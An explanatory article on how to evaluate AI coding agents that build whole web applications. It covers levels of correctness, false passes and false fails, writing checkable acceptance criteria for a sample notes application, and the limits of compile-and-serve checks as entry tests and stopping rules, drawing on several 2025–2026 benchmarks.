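# How to evaluate AI coding agents on whole-application builds: functional checks, compile-and-serve criteria, and their limits

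## What it means for an agent-built application to be correct

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer through tools. It reads and writes files, runs terminal commands and often has a browser. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the task, tools and limits. The harness executes each tool call the model issues and returns the result, until the model replies in text without another call. The minimal agent in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a study of agents that write web applications, is little more than this loop.

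In a whole-application build, the agent starts with a written specification and an almost empty folder. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 such tasks. Its specifications are short and read as if a non-programmer had typed them. They describe applications such as a habit tracker, a service for finding and reserving parking, and an internal tool for approving purchases. The folder holds little besides the addresses and keys of a database, a mail server and a payment service in test mode. Within five hours, the agent has to design the database tables, write the pages that users see and the code behind them, handle sign-up and login where the application needs them, and package the files so that one command builds and launches everything. The result can then be judged correct by several standards, some much stricter than others.

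Older benchmarks mostly didn't need to define correctness for a whole application because their tasks were small. Each task in HumanEval (2021) is to write one function. The prompt gives the function's name and describes what it should return, so a unit test, a short program that calls one piece of code with a known input and compares the output with the expected result, can check any submission without examining how it works inside. Each task in SWE-bench (2023) is to fix a bug in one of 12 existing Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each fix is checked with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the second already passes and should continue to pass. The agent sees neither group, and the fix counts only if every test passes.

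Evaluation then changed to match how people were using the models. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) describes a progression from self-contained problems to single issues in existing code, and then to building software from scratch. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) links the last step to users who once expected a fragment of code and now expect a usable product. The newer tasks also separate models that the older ones hardly distinguish. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench and 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench.

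### From "it compiles" to "it does what was needed"

Suppose a club wants an application that lets members reserve a room by the hour. The specification contains four functional requirements, or things the application must do: a member can reserve a free hour, nobody can reserve an hour that another member holds, members can cancel their own reservations, and members cannot cancel anyone else's. An evaluator might make any of six claims about the finished build.

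| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It compiles | The build command ends without errors | The program crashes at launch because it cannot find its database |
| 2. It starts | The program launches and keeps running | It listens at the wrong address, so no browser reaches it |
| 3. It answers requests | A page arrives at the expected address | The "Reserve" button does nothing |
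| 4. A feature works once | One member reserves ten o'clock and sees the booking | A second member can reserve the same ten o'clock |
| 5. It meets every stated requirement | All four requirements hold, for every member and every hour | The club lets the room by the half-hour on busy evenings, and nobody wrote that down |
| 6. It does what the user needed | The club runs its bookings on it and throws away the paper diary | The club's needs may change |

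Each claim is weaker than the one below it. An application that satisfies a later claim will normally satisfy the earlier ones too, but it can satisfy an earlier claim and fail a later one in the ways listed in the right-hand column. There are exceptions to this ordering. A plain JavaScript project may have no compile step, and some development servers run code that a type-checker rejects. The link between claims 5 and 6 is the loosest, since a club whose members never cancel would be satisfied with an application in which cancelling is broken. Still, an evaluator can reject a build for failing the early claims, but should almost never accept one because it passes them.

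On the evidence so far, most failures occur after the code has built and loaded. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write whole projects and classified the failures across 446 of them. In 17.2% of the failures, the tests could not begin because the code would not build, import or load. The other 82.8% came later, as wrong behaviour, crashes or timeouts. The models wrote everything in one pass and could not run their own code, which if anything should have increased the share of failures in which the tests could not begin.

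Agents can test as they go, and the better ones produce applications that start reliably. Tran and colleagues check each application with workflows, sequences of user actions and expected results that each test one feature. An application that fails to start fails all of its workflows. Among the five weakest of their 16 models, 14.0% of applications never started. Among the five strongest, every application started, but 12.8% were reachable and passed no workflows, and only 8.8% passed every workflow. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows on average. Models have improved a good deal since. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a later version of the benchmark, with 83.5%. The share of applications that start but pass no workflows has probably fallen, at least for the top models, but even at that score, many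 workflows still fail in applications that start.

The gap between claims 3 and 4 is easy to overlook because a page can look finished. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 agent systems detailed design mock-ups to turn into working applications, then located each button and field in the running result and tried it. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems did worse on behaviour than on having the right component in the right place. The team found unresponsive controls in 90.1% of the web applications it audited. An application with one unresponsive control can still be useful, but a screenshot would not reveal the fault.

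The gap between claims 4 and 5 is partly a matter of arithmetic. BackendForge tests only the server side of an application, which stores data and answers requests, and counts a task as solved only if the service passes all of its tests, about 141 per task on average. If each of *n* tests passed independently with probability *p*, the whole service would pass with probability *pⁿ*, which is about 24% for *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 141. Real failures cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how an agent can get nearly every detail right and still rarely deliver a service with no faults. The requirements that agents missed were mostly ordinary ones, such as preventing one user from reading another's data, rejecting invalid input, and carrying a change through to the records that depend on it.

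Claim 6 is a different kind of claim because the evidence for it lies outside the specification. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an entry-level certificate for testers, uses "verification" for checking a system against its specified requirements and "validation" for checking it against what its users need in practice. It calls confusing the two the absence-of-defects fallacy. Nearly all the benchmarks in this field do verification, not validation. They can only approximate a check of whether the club is happy, by using specifications that resemble real requests.

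### False passes and false fails

Any check can err in two ways. A false pass reports success when the application does not meet the requirement, and a false fail reports failure when it does. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* lists these as synonyms for "false negative" and "false positive" respectively. Those two terms are easy to mix up because "positive" here means that the test reported a defect.

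In the club's application, a check could record a false pass if the evaluator cancels a reservation and the entry disappears from the screen, but returns after a reload because the page had only hidden it. A script that looks for a button labeled "Cancel" could record a false fail if the application's working cancel button is labeled "Release this hour".

BackendForge gives an unusually clear measure of the first error because Guo and colleagues tested the same services twice. They began with 7,250 tests across 56 tasks. They then had an agent look for behaviour that the specification required but their own reference version got wrong, which added 640 tests, an increase of 8.8%. GPT-5.5 solved 31 of the 56 tasks under the original tests and 16 under the enlarged set, so 15 of its original passes were false. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 33 to 10, so 23 of its passes were false. Guo and colleagues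 acknowledge that the enlarged set cannot cover everything, so some of the remaining passes may also be false.

False passes occur even when the task is a single small program with a precise specification. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site, and verified bugs in 589 of them, or about 3%, which is a lower bound.

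The best-documented false fails come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI had experts review 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The sample was of hard cases, so the figure does not apply to the whole set, but these 82 flawed problems alone make up about one in six of the 500. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentions, so even a sound fix fails at the import if it lacks that function. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check the repair of three.

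The problem remains when a language model writes the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write test suites for single functions, then ran known-correct solutions against them. The suites accepted only 19–42% of those solutions because the models had added requirements that were not in the task. Most of the models were older open models that wrote the tests in a single pass, without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped a Claude Opus model considerably but did not help GPT-5.1.

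Reducing one of these errors can also increase the other. More and stricter tests can reduce false passes, but each added test may require something that nobody asked for. While enlarging its test set, BackendForge used a second agent to compare each candidate test with the specification. The agent rejected 113 tests, most often because they relied on an overly broad reading of the task or contained assertions it did not support.

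### Many right answers to one specification

A specification leaves most decisions open. The club's application could show a calendar or a list, keep its bookings at an address ending in `/bookings` or `/reservations`, and ask for confirmation before a cancellation or offer an undo afterwards. Any combination of these would meet the four requirements. A tester might not realise that some decisions are open. When a program asks a server to delete a record that does not exist, the server may reply with code 404, "not found", or with code 204, which signals success. Guo and colleagues use this case to show how a hidden requirement can enter a test. Both replies are reasonable, so a test that accepts only one is wrong unless the specification requires that reply.

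The root difficulty in judging a whole new application is that the agent chooses the file names, addresses, labels and order of screens that a test has to rely on. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) describes both the code structure and the interaction of such applications as often unpredictable. When an agent writes a single function, its choices are confined to the function's internals, which tests don't check. When it fixes a bug, the existing project already settles most of the names, and cases like `get_annotation` are exceptions.

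*Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) explains that the benchmark's team wanted to use ordinary unit tests but could not write them without knowing the project's structure "or even the name of any endpoints" (an endpoint is an address at which a program accepts one kind of request). The team could have told the agent which names to use, but then the task would no longer have resembled anything a real user types.

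Pan and colleagues measured how much a test score can depend on names alone. On a task to build a library for hiding messages in images, GPT-5.2 scored 0.17 without a list of the module names used in the tests and 0.67 with it. Half of the tests changed result, which Pan and colleagues traced mainly to wrong entry points and module paths. One project and one model are too few to generalise the size of the effect, but an evaluator who saw only the lower score would have badly misjudged the code.

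One response is to fix the interface in advance. BackendForge gives the agent a contract in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists every endpoint with its inputs and reply codes. *ProjDevBench* (2026) prescribes the input and output formats of each project. Tests can then be exact, and anyone can repeat them with little effort. But a person has already done part of the design, so the result no longer shows whether the agent could have done that part itself. BackendForge also leaves the user interface out of its evaluation entirely.

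The other response is to leave the implementation mostly open and test only what a user can see. Vibe Code Bench describes its workflows in plain language and has a browser agent, an AI model that operates a web browser, click through them, so "Release this hour" should pass as readily as "Cancel". This method is less exact because the browser agent has to judge whether the screen shows what the workflow calls for, and judges differ. When Tran and colleagues compared browser agents with human testers step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the humans on 86.4% of steps and GPT-5.2 on only 36.1%. The benchmark still requires coding agents to use a prescribed set of web technologies and start command, because Tran and colleagues found that applications built without these requirements varied too much to evaluate consistently at scale.

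Evaluation is easier when an agent rewrites existing software. If it re-implements a C compiler, for example, evaluators can reuse the tests of existing compilers and compare its output with the old program's. A new application has no predecessor, as *TestSuiteBench* (2026) points out, so its tests must come from the specification. That benchmark gives agents the specifications of 165 open-source applications, asks for a complete test suite for each, and runs the suites against versions with deliberately planted faults, so each fault a suite misses is a false pass. The best of six recent models caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six caught fewer than 40%.

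## Turning the specification into requirements that can be checked

If the tests for a new application have to come from its specification, someone must turn the specification into a list a tester can work through. This takes five steps: splitting the specification into single requirements, writing each as an action with an observable result, deleting anything the specification does not ask for, having a second person look for ambiguity, and freezing the list before anyone sees a build. These steps are simple in principle, but even carefully reviewed benchmarks contain mistakes.

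Suppose an agent receives this specification for a shared-notes application:

> Build a web application for keeping notes. People sign up with an email address and a password, and log in. They can create, edit and delete notes. They can also search the text of their notes, with results that update as they type. Notes must survive a restart of the application. A user can share a note with another user, who can read it but not change it. Nobody can read a note unless they wrote it or its author shared it with them.

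It contains eight functional requirements.

| | Requirement | Action | Observable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Sign up and log in | Sign up, then log in from a fresh browser | The right password opens the account and a wrong one does not |
| R2 | Create a note | Write a note, save it if the application has a save button, and reload the page | The note is there with its text |
| R3 | Edit a note | Change the text and reload | The new text has replaced the old |
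| R4 | Delete a note | Delete one of two notes and reload | Only the other note remains |
| R5 | Search as you type | Type a word from one of two notes without pressing Enter | The results show only the matching note |
| R6 | Notes survive a restart | Stop the application, start it again and log in | The earlier notes are still there |
| R7 | Share a note read-only | Share a note with a second user, who tries to change it | The second user can read the note, and its text stays the same |
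| R8 | No access to unshared notes | A second user looks for a private note | None of its text appears |

A requirement is small enough when a tester can answer "pass" or "fail" without qualification. The specification's phrase "create, edit and delete" becomes three requirements because an agent could easily get only two of them right. Signing up and logging in form one requirement because only a successful login shows that the sign-up worked. Read-only sharing and the ban on reading unshared notes both concern permissions, but they are separate requirements because an application can share notes correctly and still show every note to everyone. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which tests apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, uses a similar rule. Its curators divide each long specification into scenarios, each a coherent path through the app, and then into single behaviours that an agent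 can implement and a tester can verify independently.

### Writing out an acceptance criterion

The table is too brief to test from because it mostly leaves out the starting state. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 front-end problems, has 2,596 criteria, and each comes with preconditions, actions, expected observations and the kinds of evidence that count. Three of the notes requirements, written out with the first three of those parts, look like this:

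- *Search as you type (R5).* Ana has logged in and has two notes, "buy milk" and "train at nine". She types "milk" into the search field and presses nothing else. Within five seconds, the results include "buy milk" and not "train at nine".
- *Share a note read-only (R7).* Ana has the note "train at nine", and Ben has an account. Ana shares the note with Ben. In another browser, Ben logs in, opens the note and tries to change "nine" to "ten". He can read the note, and after Ana reloads her page it still reads "train at nine".
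- *No access to unshared notes (R8).* Ana has a note that reads "surprise party" and has shared it with nobody. She searches for "party" and finds it. In another browser, Ben searches for "party", looks through every list of notes the application offers him, and opens the web address that Ana's browser showed for the note. The words "surprise party" never appear on his screen.

Most of the detail is there to prevent a wrong verdict. Ana types the whole word "milk" because the specification does not say whether "mil" should match. The evaluator added the five-second limit because a tester has to stop waiting at some point, and it should be long enough that any reasonable build meets it. The application may stop Ben from changing the note either by giving him no edit button or by refusing to save. He uses a second browser so that the test doesn't depend on a log-out button, which the specification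 never mentions.

Ana's own search in R8 is a control. If a build's search never finds anything, Ben's search will come up empty too, which on its own would look like good privacy. If Ana's search fails, the tester should rely on the lists and the web address, since R5 already records the broken search. Any criterion that requires something *not* to happen needs a control like this, because otherwise a build in which nothing works would pass.

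The result must also be observable to the person or program checking it. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes tests for 46 small web applications, each written as a starting state, an action and an outcome in the form "Given, When, Then". One test for a virtual piano reads roughly: given that the page has loaded, when the user clicks the white key A, then the piano must play the sound and briefly highlight the key. The test code inspects the page for the highlight, but the step for the sound contains only the Python statement `pass`, which does nothing, so a silent piano passes as long as its keys light up.

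### Ambiguity, additions and the freeze

Suppose the notes specification had said "Notes should be easy to find" and nothing about search. One tester might accept an alphabetical list, while another might insist on a search field. Liu, Huang and colleagues give a similar example from a dictionary application, where "manage words" could mean editing entries or bookmarking them. The evaluator can fix this by asking whoever wrote the sentence what they meant and replacing it with something like "Users can search the text of their notes, with results that update as they type". The new sentence has to go into both the specification and the evaluator's list, or the agent will lose marks for a requirement it never saw. If the specification is a real user's request that can't be changed, the evaluator should either accept every reasonable reading or drop the criterion.

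Added requirements are harder to notice than vague wording because they tend to be good ideas. A first draft of the criteria for the notes list might include a confirmation before deletion, a minimum password length and newest-first ordering, none of which the specification supports. A simple safeguard is to quote, next to each criterion, the words that justify it. For BackendForge, a benchmark of server-side applications, Guo and colleagues instructed the agent that wrote the tests to trace every assertion to the specification or the interface contract. Criteria that follow directly from the specification can stay. If a deleted note returns after a reload, the application has not deleted it, even though the specification never says "permanently".

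For each criterion, the second reader can ask whether an application could follow the specification and still fail (a false fail), or break it and still pass (a false pass). A second reader may also think of tests that the first writer missed. Before settling on their final method, Liu, Huang and colleagues had five people without a testing background write tests with the help of a chatbot. Agreement between the five was poor. They averaged 6.5 tests per project, but pooling their tests and removing duplicates gave 14.

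It also helps to test the tests. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the test writers work separately from the people who write the reference program, so that the tests follow the specification rather than the program. For some tasks, the team also runs the tests on valid alternative programs, which should pass, and on deliberately faulty ones, which should fail. The faulty programs matter because an empty test step passes on any program. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that all their executable tests passed validation, but running them on a piano app with its sound removed would have exposed this problem.

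Evaluators should freeze the list before they see any builds, because a build influences what they expect. An evaluator who has just used a notes application with an elegant sharing dialog may start to treat a dialog as the normal way to share. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where agents build browser games, a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria after the rest of the specification is final and before any game exists. Guo and colleagues fixed their first set of tests before building their own reference service, to avoid fitting the tests to it.

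An early freeze can lock in mistakes that only become obvious when an agent tries the task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* deals with this by having four coding models attempt each task that passes a first human review, then reviewing the task again before accepting it. For something the size of the notes application, one or two trial builds, excluded from the comparison, would probably be enough. If an error turns up after the freeze, the evaluator should correct it and mark every build again, including those that had passed.

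### Fixing the interface or describing what users see

The evaluator also has to decide how much of the application's interface to prescribe. For the notes application, a fixed interface might require that a request to `/notes` with a `text` field create a note, that `/notes?search=milk` return the matches, and that a request for somebody else's private note return code 404. A script could then test everything in the table except the "as you type" half of R5, which happens in the page and not on the server. The tests would take seconds and could be repeated exactly on every build. They could also catch a leak that Ben would never see on his screen, in which the server sends him all of Ana's notes and the page hides them.

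In return, the agent has less to design. If it receives a `shared_with` field, it no longer has to work out that each note needs a list of readers.

The three criteria above describe only what users do and see, so a person or a browser agent can check them on any build, though more slowly and less precisely than a script would.

Some benchmarks compromise by fixing certain details and leaving the rest to the agent. E2EDev leaves the layout to the agent but requires hidden labels in the page's code, such as `piano-key-a`, so that a script can find each key wherever the agent puts it. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent receives an incomplete request and has to question a simulated client. The benchmark fixes only how to run the software, what inputs it accepts and what it produces. The agent can learn those details from the task materials and the client, and it chooses the internal design itself.

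A fixed interface is better for testing server logic, or when the evaluator expects to run the same tests hundreds of times. The criteria should describe visible behaviour when the evaluator wants to know whether someone who cannot program would get what they asked for.

### Where benchmark lists come from

A benchmark team can start from a user's request, write the specification and tests together, or work backwards from a finished application. Each approach makes some mistakes more likely.

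*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from 369 requests that people had typed into a company-internal site for comparing AI-built web applications. The requests ranged from 7 to 37,903 characters, with a median of 105, and the team labelled 63.4% of them as not fully specified. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each wrote a checklist for every request, Claude Opus 4.8 merged the three by majority vote, and human experts validated the result. The rule was to add nothing that was absent from the request. This produced 5,088 criteria, with between 2 and 77 for each request. Of these, 2,706 concern functions, 1,447 content and 935 visual design.

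Majority voting is a sensible way to remove requirements that one model invented, although it can also remove a real requirement that only one model noticed. The larger limitation is that a list of requirements can't be more demanding than the request it is based on. The weakest of the 17 models that Liu, Zou and colleagues tested met 87.2% of the functional criteria, and the strongest met 97.6%. The scores are probably this high partly because short requests support only a few easy criteria. The tasks are also front-end only, so they don't test the kind of server-side storage and access control that R6 and R8 depend on.

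For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues wrote the specifications and tests in pairs. They took ideas from consumer products, start-up proposals, consulting case studies and common business needs, and generated a short specification for each, followed by 6 to 23 workflows. Product managers and software engineers edited both. Two senior project managers then reviewed everything for ambiguity, information missing from the specification, and workflows that depended on one another. Each specification was meant to contain everything the tests need and no more. Krishnan's practical version of this standard is that independent developers should be able to use the specification to build an application that passes every test. Such a specification makes the test fairer than a seven-character request would, although it is tidier than what many real users would provide.

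E2EDev derived its requirements from finished applications. Liu, Huang and colleagues selected 46 popular open-source web projects and had language models propose requirements from the code, which people then checked against the running application. The result was 244 requirements and 703 tests. People had to repair about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the tests, mostly because the test descriptions were too vague to turn into code. Working from a finished application guarantees that the requirements are achievable, but incidental details can become requirements too. For example, the keys in a piano application must lose their highlight after 150 milliseconds. The agent is told about this detail, but a user would be unlikely to ask for it.

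### Demands nobody made and requirements nobody tests

Models can now draft most of such a list. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, the descriptions of 101 web applications from an existing benchmark. They asked it to list each application's distinct behaviours and write one test for each, and reminded it to consider navigation, appearance and behaviour that the description only implies. Another model then compared the tests with 647 criteria that people had written for the same applications, counting a criterion as covered only if the tests included all its essential actions, details and outcomes. The tests covered 575 criteria (88.9%), including every criterion for 56 of the 101 applications.

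Of the 72 criteria the tests missed, 43 concerned functions, 23 the presentation of data and 6 visual design. Many combined several demands, including details the description did not state, such as a confirmation message, a notification or a particular order. If a description never mentions a confirmation message, the mistake may be in the human-written criterion that requires one rather than in the generated tests, in which case 88.9% understates how well the model did.

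The figure also does not measure what the model added. The model wrote 23.5 tests per application, compared with 6.4 human-written criteria. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to a finer division of the requirements, which is plausible, but they did not report how many of the extra tests demanded something the description did not support. They treat the generated tests as a draft for the user to review, which seems right.

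Human review doesn't catch everything either. Tran and colleagues print one complete specification, for a short-message social network called Zeeter, along with ten workflows. The specification limits posts to 280 characters. The matching workflow tries to publish 281 and requires the application to block the post and display a message saying that it is too long. An editor that stops accepting characters at 280 would respect the limit but probably fail the workflow. The general instructions that every agent receives call for "user feedback for all operations", which partly supports requiring a message, but they don't require this design. The workflow has six substeps and needs 90% of them to pass, so one failure is enough to fail it. Another workflow requires "Trending", which the specification never defines, to rank an older post with one like above a newer post with none.

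The same example contains the opposite error. The specification lets members edit and delete *only* their own posts. One workflow's stated purpose is to check this rule, but its steps only have a member edit and delete her own post. No member tries to change someone else's post in any of the ten workflows, so an application that let any member delete any post could pass them all.

BackendForge suggests that gaps of this kind follow a pattern. Of its original tests, 36.4% checked the basic shape of requests and replies, 14.4% checked permissions, and only 2.4% checked whether stored data stayed consistent. Of the 640 tests that Guo and colleagues added later, none checked basic shape, 29.8% checked permissions, and 19.7% checked stored data. The first draft of a requirements list tends to follow the features that a specification names. Rules about what must stay private or unchanged (R6, R7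 and R8 in the notes application) are easier to overlook.

A simple way to look for both errors is to draw a grid with a row for each requirement and a column for each test, and mark which test checks which requirement. Any requirement without a test then shows up as an empty row, and any test that matches no requirement as an empty column. An evaluator who went by titles would wrongly mark the Zeeter workflow as checking its requirement, because the title matches. The evaluator has to compare the workflow's steps with each part of the requirement, including the word "only".

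Tests can fill the whole grid and still miss faults. The agents in *TestSuiteBench* missed many planted faults even though 88% of their tests were valid, meaning that the correct program passed them. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%, so misunderstanding the specification was not the main problem. Its tests were often too simple. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, and the planted fault made the command ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two and found it. R5 needs two notes for a similar reason. If the account contained only "buy milk", a search that always lists everything would pass.

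## Deciding when a build is finished: the compile-and-serve rule

Even with a fixed list of requirements, an evaluator needs a definite version of the application to test. An agent may say it has finished when the project still fails to compile, or may still be editing when its session ends. The compile-and-serve rule requires, at a minimum, that the project build without errors, start, and answer requests at an address. The rule is useful as an entry check before the functional tests, but it is a poor signal for ending the agent's work.

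### Six steps from files to a loaded page

For the shared-notes application, written in JavaScript or TypeScript, the procedure might look like this.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean machine | Copies only the delivered files into a new container, an isolated environment that works like a fresh computer | Nothing yet, but the later steps now test the files and not the agent's own machine |
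| Install | Runs `npm ci`, which installs the packages the project lists | Every listed package exists and the versions fit together |
| Compile | Runs `npm run build` and checks that it reports success | The build tool could read the code and find the files it refers to |
| Start | Runs the documented start command | The program launches without crashing at once |
| Wait | Requests the address every second, up to a limit | Something answers there |
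| Load | Opens the address in a browser and reads the console, where the browser lists script errors | The page's code runs and displays something |

The clean machine matters because an agent's own machine accumulates things the project doesn't declare, such as a package the agent installed by hand or a server still running in the background. In Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues warn agents that the test machine will have no cached images (the saved templates from which containers start), so the build command has to work from scratch.

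Installation can give different results on different days. `npm ci` needs a lock file, which records the exact version of every package. If the agent didn't deliver one, the evaluator can use `npm install`, but this may fetch newer versions than the agent used. Saving the lock file that `npm install` produces at least makes later tests of the same build consistent.

An application can compile successfully even when its code contains mistakes that break it. Vite, the build tool that Vibe Code Bench prescribes, can build TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. But it removes these declarations without checking them. If the application stores a note's words under `text` and the page reads them from `body`, a type checker would normally report the mistake. Vite would build the page anyway, and Ana would see blank notes. An evaluator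 can run the type checker separately with `tsc --noEmit` and record the result. Rejecting a build for type errors would be too strict, because plenty of code with type errors runs correctly.

Depending on the start command, an application can run even though it fails to compile. Many projects can start either a production server, which delivers files that the build step has already produced, or a development server, which prepares each file when a browser asks for it. Suppose the sharing page loads only on demand and imports a file that the agent never wrote. The production build stops with an error, but under the development server the rest of the application works until someone opens that page.

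Settings can cause the same problem. Vals AI describes agents that got stuck passing the database's address to the page. They supplied it through an option that takes effect only when the container runs, after the build step had produced the page's code without it. A development server might have picked up the address. Vibe Code Bench therefore tells agents to build the project and serve the result, and to avoid `npm run dev`, the usual command for starting a development server.

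A response from the address may also say little about whether the application works. Many web applications are single-page applications, in which the server sends one nearly empty HTML file, the shell, and a script in the browser fills it in. To let users bookmark pages inside the application, the server often returns this shell for every address it doesn't recognise, with status code 200, "OK". A request for `/notes` then succeeds, but so does one for `/no-such-page-7431`. Even `/api/notes`, which ought to return data, may return the shell when the program behind it never started. The evaluator can quickly check for this by requesting an invented address first. If it returns the shell with code 200, the evaluator should ignore status codes and check the content of each response.

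The time limit for a server to respond should allow for slow machines. Tran and colleagues set a limit of 180 seconds for start-up, and a much shorter one could fail a sound application. A server can also run inside its container but accept connections only from there, so no outside browser can reach it. This is a fault in the delivered project that the log alone would not show.

Loading the page in a browser catches blank screens that a plain request would miss. The browser console shows problems only in code that has already run, so at this point it misses errors that a click would trigger. It also lists harmless problems, such as a missing tab icon, so requiring an empty console would fail some working builds. A better check looks for uncaught errors and failed requests for the application's own scripts, and requires something recognisable on the screen, such as a way to sign up or log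 in to the notes application.

When a step fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the application or the test equipment is at fault. *WebGameBench* (2026), which has agents build browser games, gives its lowest rating, "unusable", when the delivered project causes an installation, build, serving or access failure. If the evaluator's own infrastructure breaks, the result is invalid. Running a known-good project on the same equipment helps to tell these cases apart, since it should pass all six steps. Krishnan describes a similar precaution at Vals AI. Before relying on its instructions to agents, the team asked models to build a small test application that used every available service once, and revised the instructions until all the leading models could build it.

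### A notes application that cannot save a note

Suppose an agent builds the notes application on Supabase, a database service that a web page can query directly. Any visitor's browser can send requests to the database, so the agent turns on row-level security. This makes the database check a permission rule for each row, but the agent omits the rule that lets users add notes.

The packages install, the project compiles, the server starts, and the URL responds within seconds. The browser shows a login form and an empty console. Ana signs up, logs in and sees an empty list, which is correct because she has no notes. She types "buy milk" and clicks "Save". The database rejects the new row, but the page has already added the note to the list on the screen, and its code never checks the database's response. The note disappears when she reloads the page.

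The build passes all six steps, but of the eight requirements, it meets only R1, signing up and logging in. The other seven need a saved note. R8, which forbids access to unshared notes, would pass by accident if the tester skipped the control in which Ana looks for her own note. The fix is probably a few lines in the database settings.

This kind of fault is common. Tran and colleagues classified the failed workflows in applications that had started. In 14.8% of these workflows, the application blocked an action it should have allowed, most often because of misconfigured row-level security. Problems with sign-up, login or user roles caused another 20.4%, and in 46.7% the agent had not built the feature. Because a fault in an early step can break everything that depends on it, scores tended to be very high or very low. The most common scores for applications by GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model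 at the time, were below 12.5% and above 87.5%.

The compile-and-serve rule hardly separates strong agents. In the March 2026 results of Vibe Code Bench, it would have rejected none of the top five models' applications, even though 12.8% of them scored zero. It would also have missed most of the worst builds from the weak models. Of the bottom five models' applications, 73.2% scored zero but only 14.0% failed to start, so about four in five of the zero-scoring applications had started.

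Those models are now out of date, but newer ones show a similar gap between passing easy checks and producing working software. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness, including GPT-6 Astra, on 47 game-development tasks. The average pass rate on source-code checks ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%, while the share of tasks that met every requirement ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. Checking source code is different from compiling and serving an application, so these results are only indirect evidence about the rule. They suggest that easy checks have little room left to measure improvement in agents.

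As an entry check, the rule still saves time, because there is no point in sending a tester through eight requirements on an application that won't open. It also helps to explain a low score, provided the evaluator reports it separately. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark for small server programs, gives a deployment success rate alongside functional correctness. For tasks that require agents to set up the environment as well as the code, *ABC-Bench* (2026) calculates two rates:

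- start rate = services that build and start ÷ all tasks
- functional rate = services that pass all their tests ÷ services that build and start

The functional rate, the share of started services that pass, can mislead on its own. Suppose agent A gets 90 of 100 services to start, and 45 pass, while agent B gets 40 to start, and 28 pass. B has the higher functional rate, 70% against 50%, but A delivered more working services. B may have started mainly the easy ones. Multiplying the functional rate by the share of services that started gives the share of all tasks that ended in a working service, which is the fairer basis for comparing the agents.

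### Four stopping rules

Evaluators apply the entry check to whatever the agent hands over. They use four main stopping rules, often in combination, to decide when that handover happens.

| Work ends when | What the result measures | Which agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is done | Building skill and judgement about when to stop | Those that test their own work |
| The project compiles and serves | Skill at clearing errors that block the program | Those that get a simple page running early |
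| All requirements pass, or the agent reaches a cap on rounds | Building skill combined with the tester's feedback | Those that repair well from a failure report |
| Time runs out | How much the agent and its servers can do in a fixed period | Fast ones, and those that keep a working version at hand |

Letting the agent decide when it is finished is closest to what happens when someone types a request and walks away, and it also exposes poor judgement. Vals AI found that models often submitted their work with plenty of turns (model replies) left, even though the instructions made clear that they couldn't change anything afterwards. Krishnan reports that many leading models in 2025 would submit without testing that the application built. Agents are now instructed, in capital letters, to build and start the application before submitting.

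Agents that check their work seem to do better. Across the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested, models that used their browser more times per application tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 that stayed the same after controlling for the time each model spent. This doesn't prove that testing caused the higher scores, since more capable models may test more. But if the evaluator decides when the work is finished, some of this difference between agents will disappear from the results.

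Stopping as soon as the project compiles and serves is the weakest of the four rules because it would reward agents for the order in which they work. An agent that starts with a working login page and adds features one at a time would have to stop after the login page, while one that writes everything before its first build could deliver the whole application.

The compile-and-serve rule also favors agents that choose tools with less strict requirements. In *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had six models, all since superseded, recreate web pages from screenshots in three front-end frameworks, which are toolkits for building a page from reusable parts. When GPT-4o wrote each project in one pass, 97.3% of its React projects compiled and ran, but only 71.1% of its Angular projects did. Angular has stricter rules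 for how the parts connect. A single HTML file needs no compilation. An evaluator who counts successful compiles should therefore make every agent use the same framework, because otherwise the results will partly reflect differences between frameworks.

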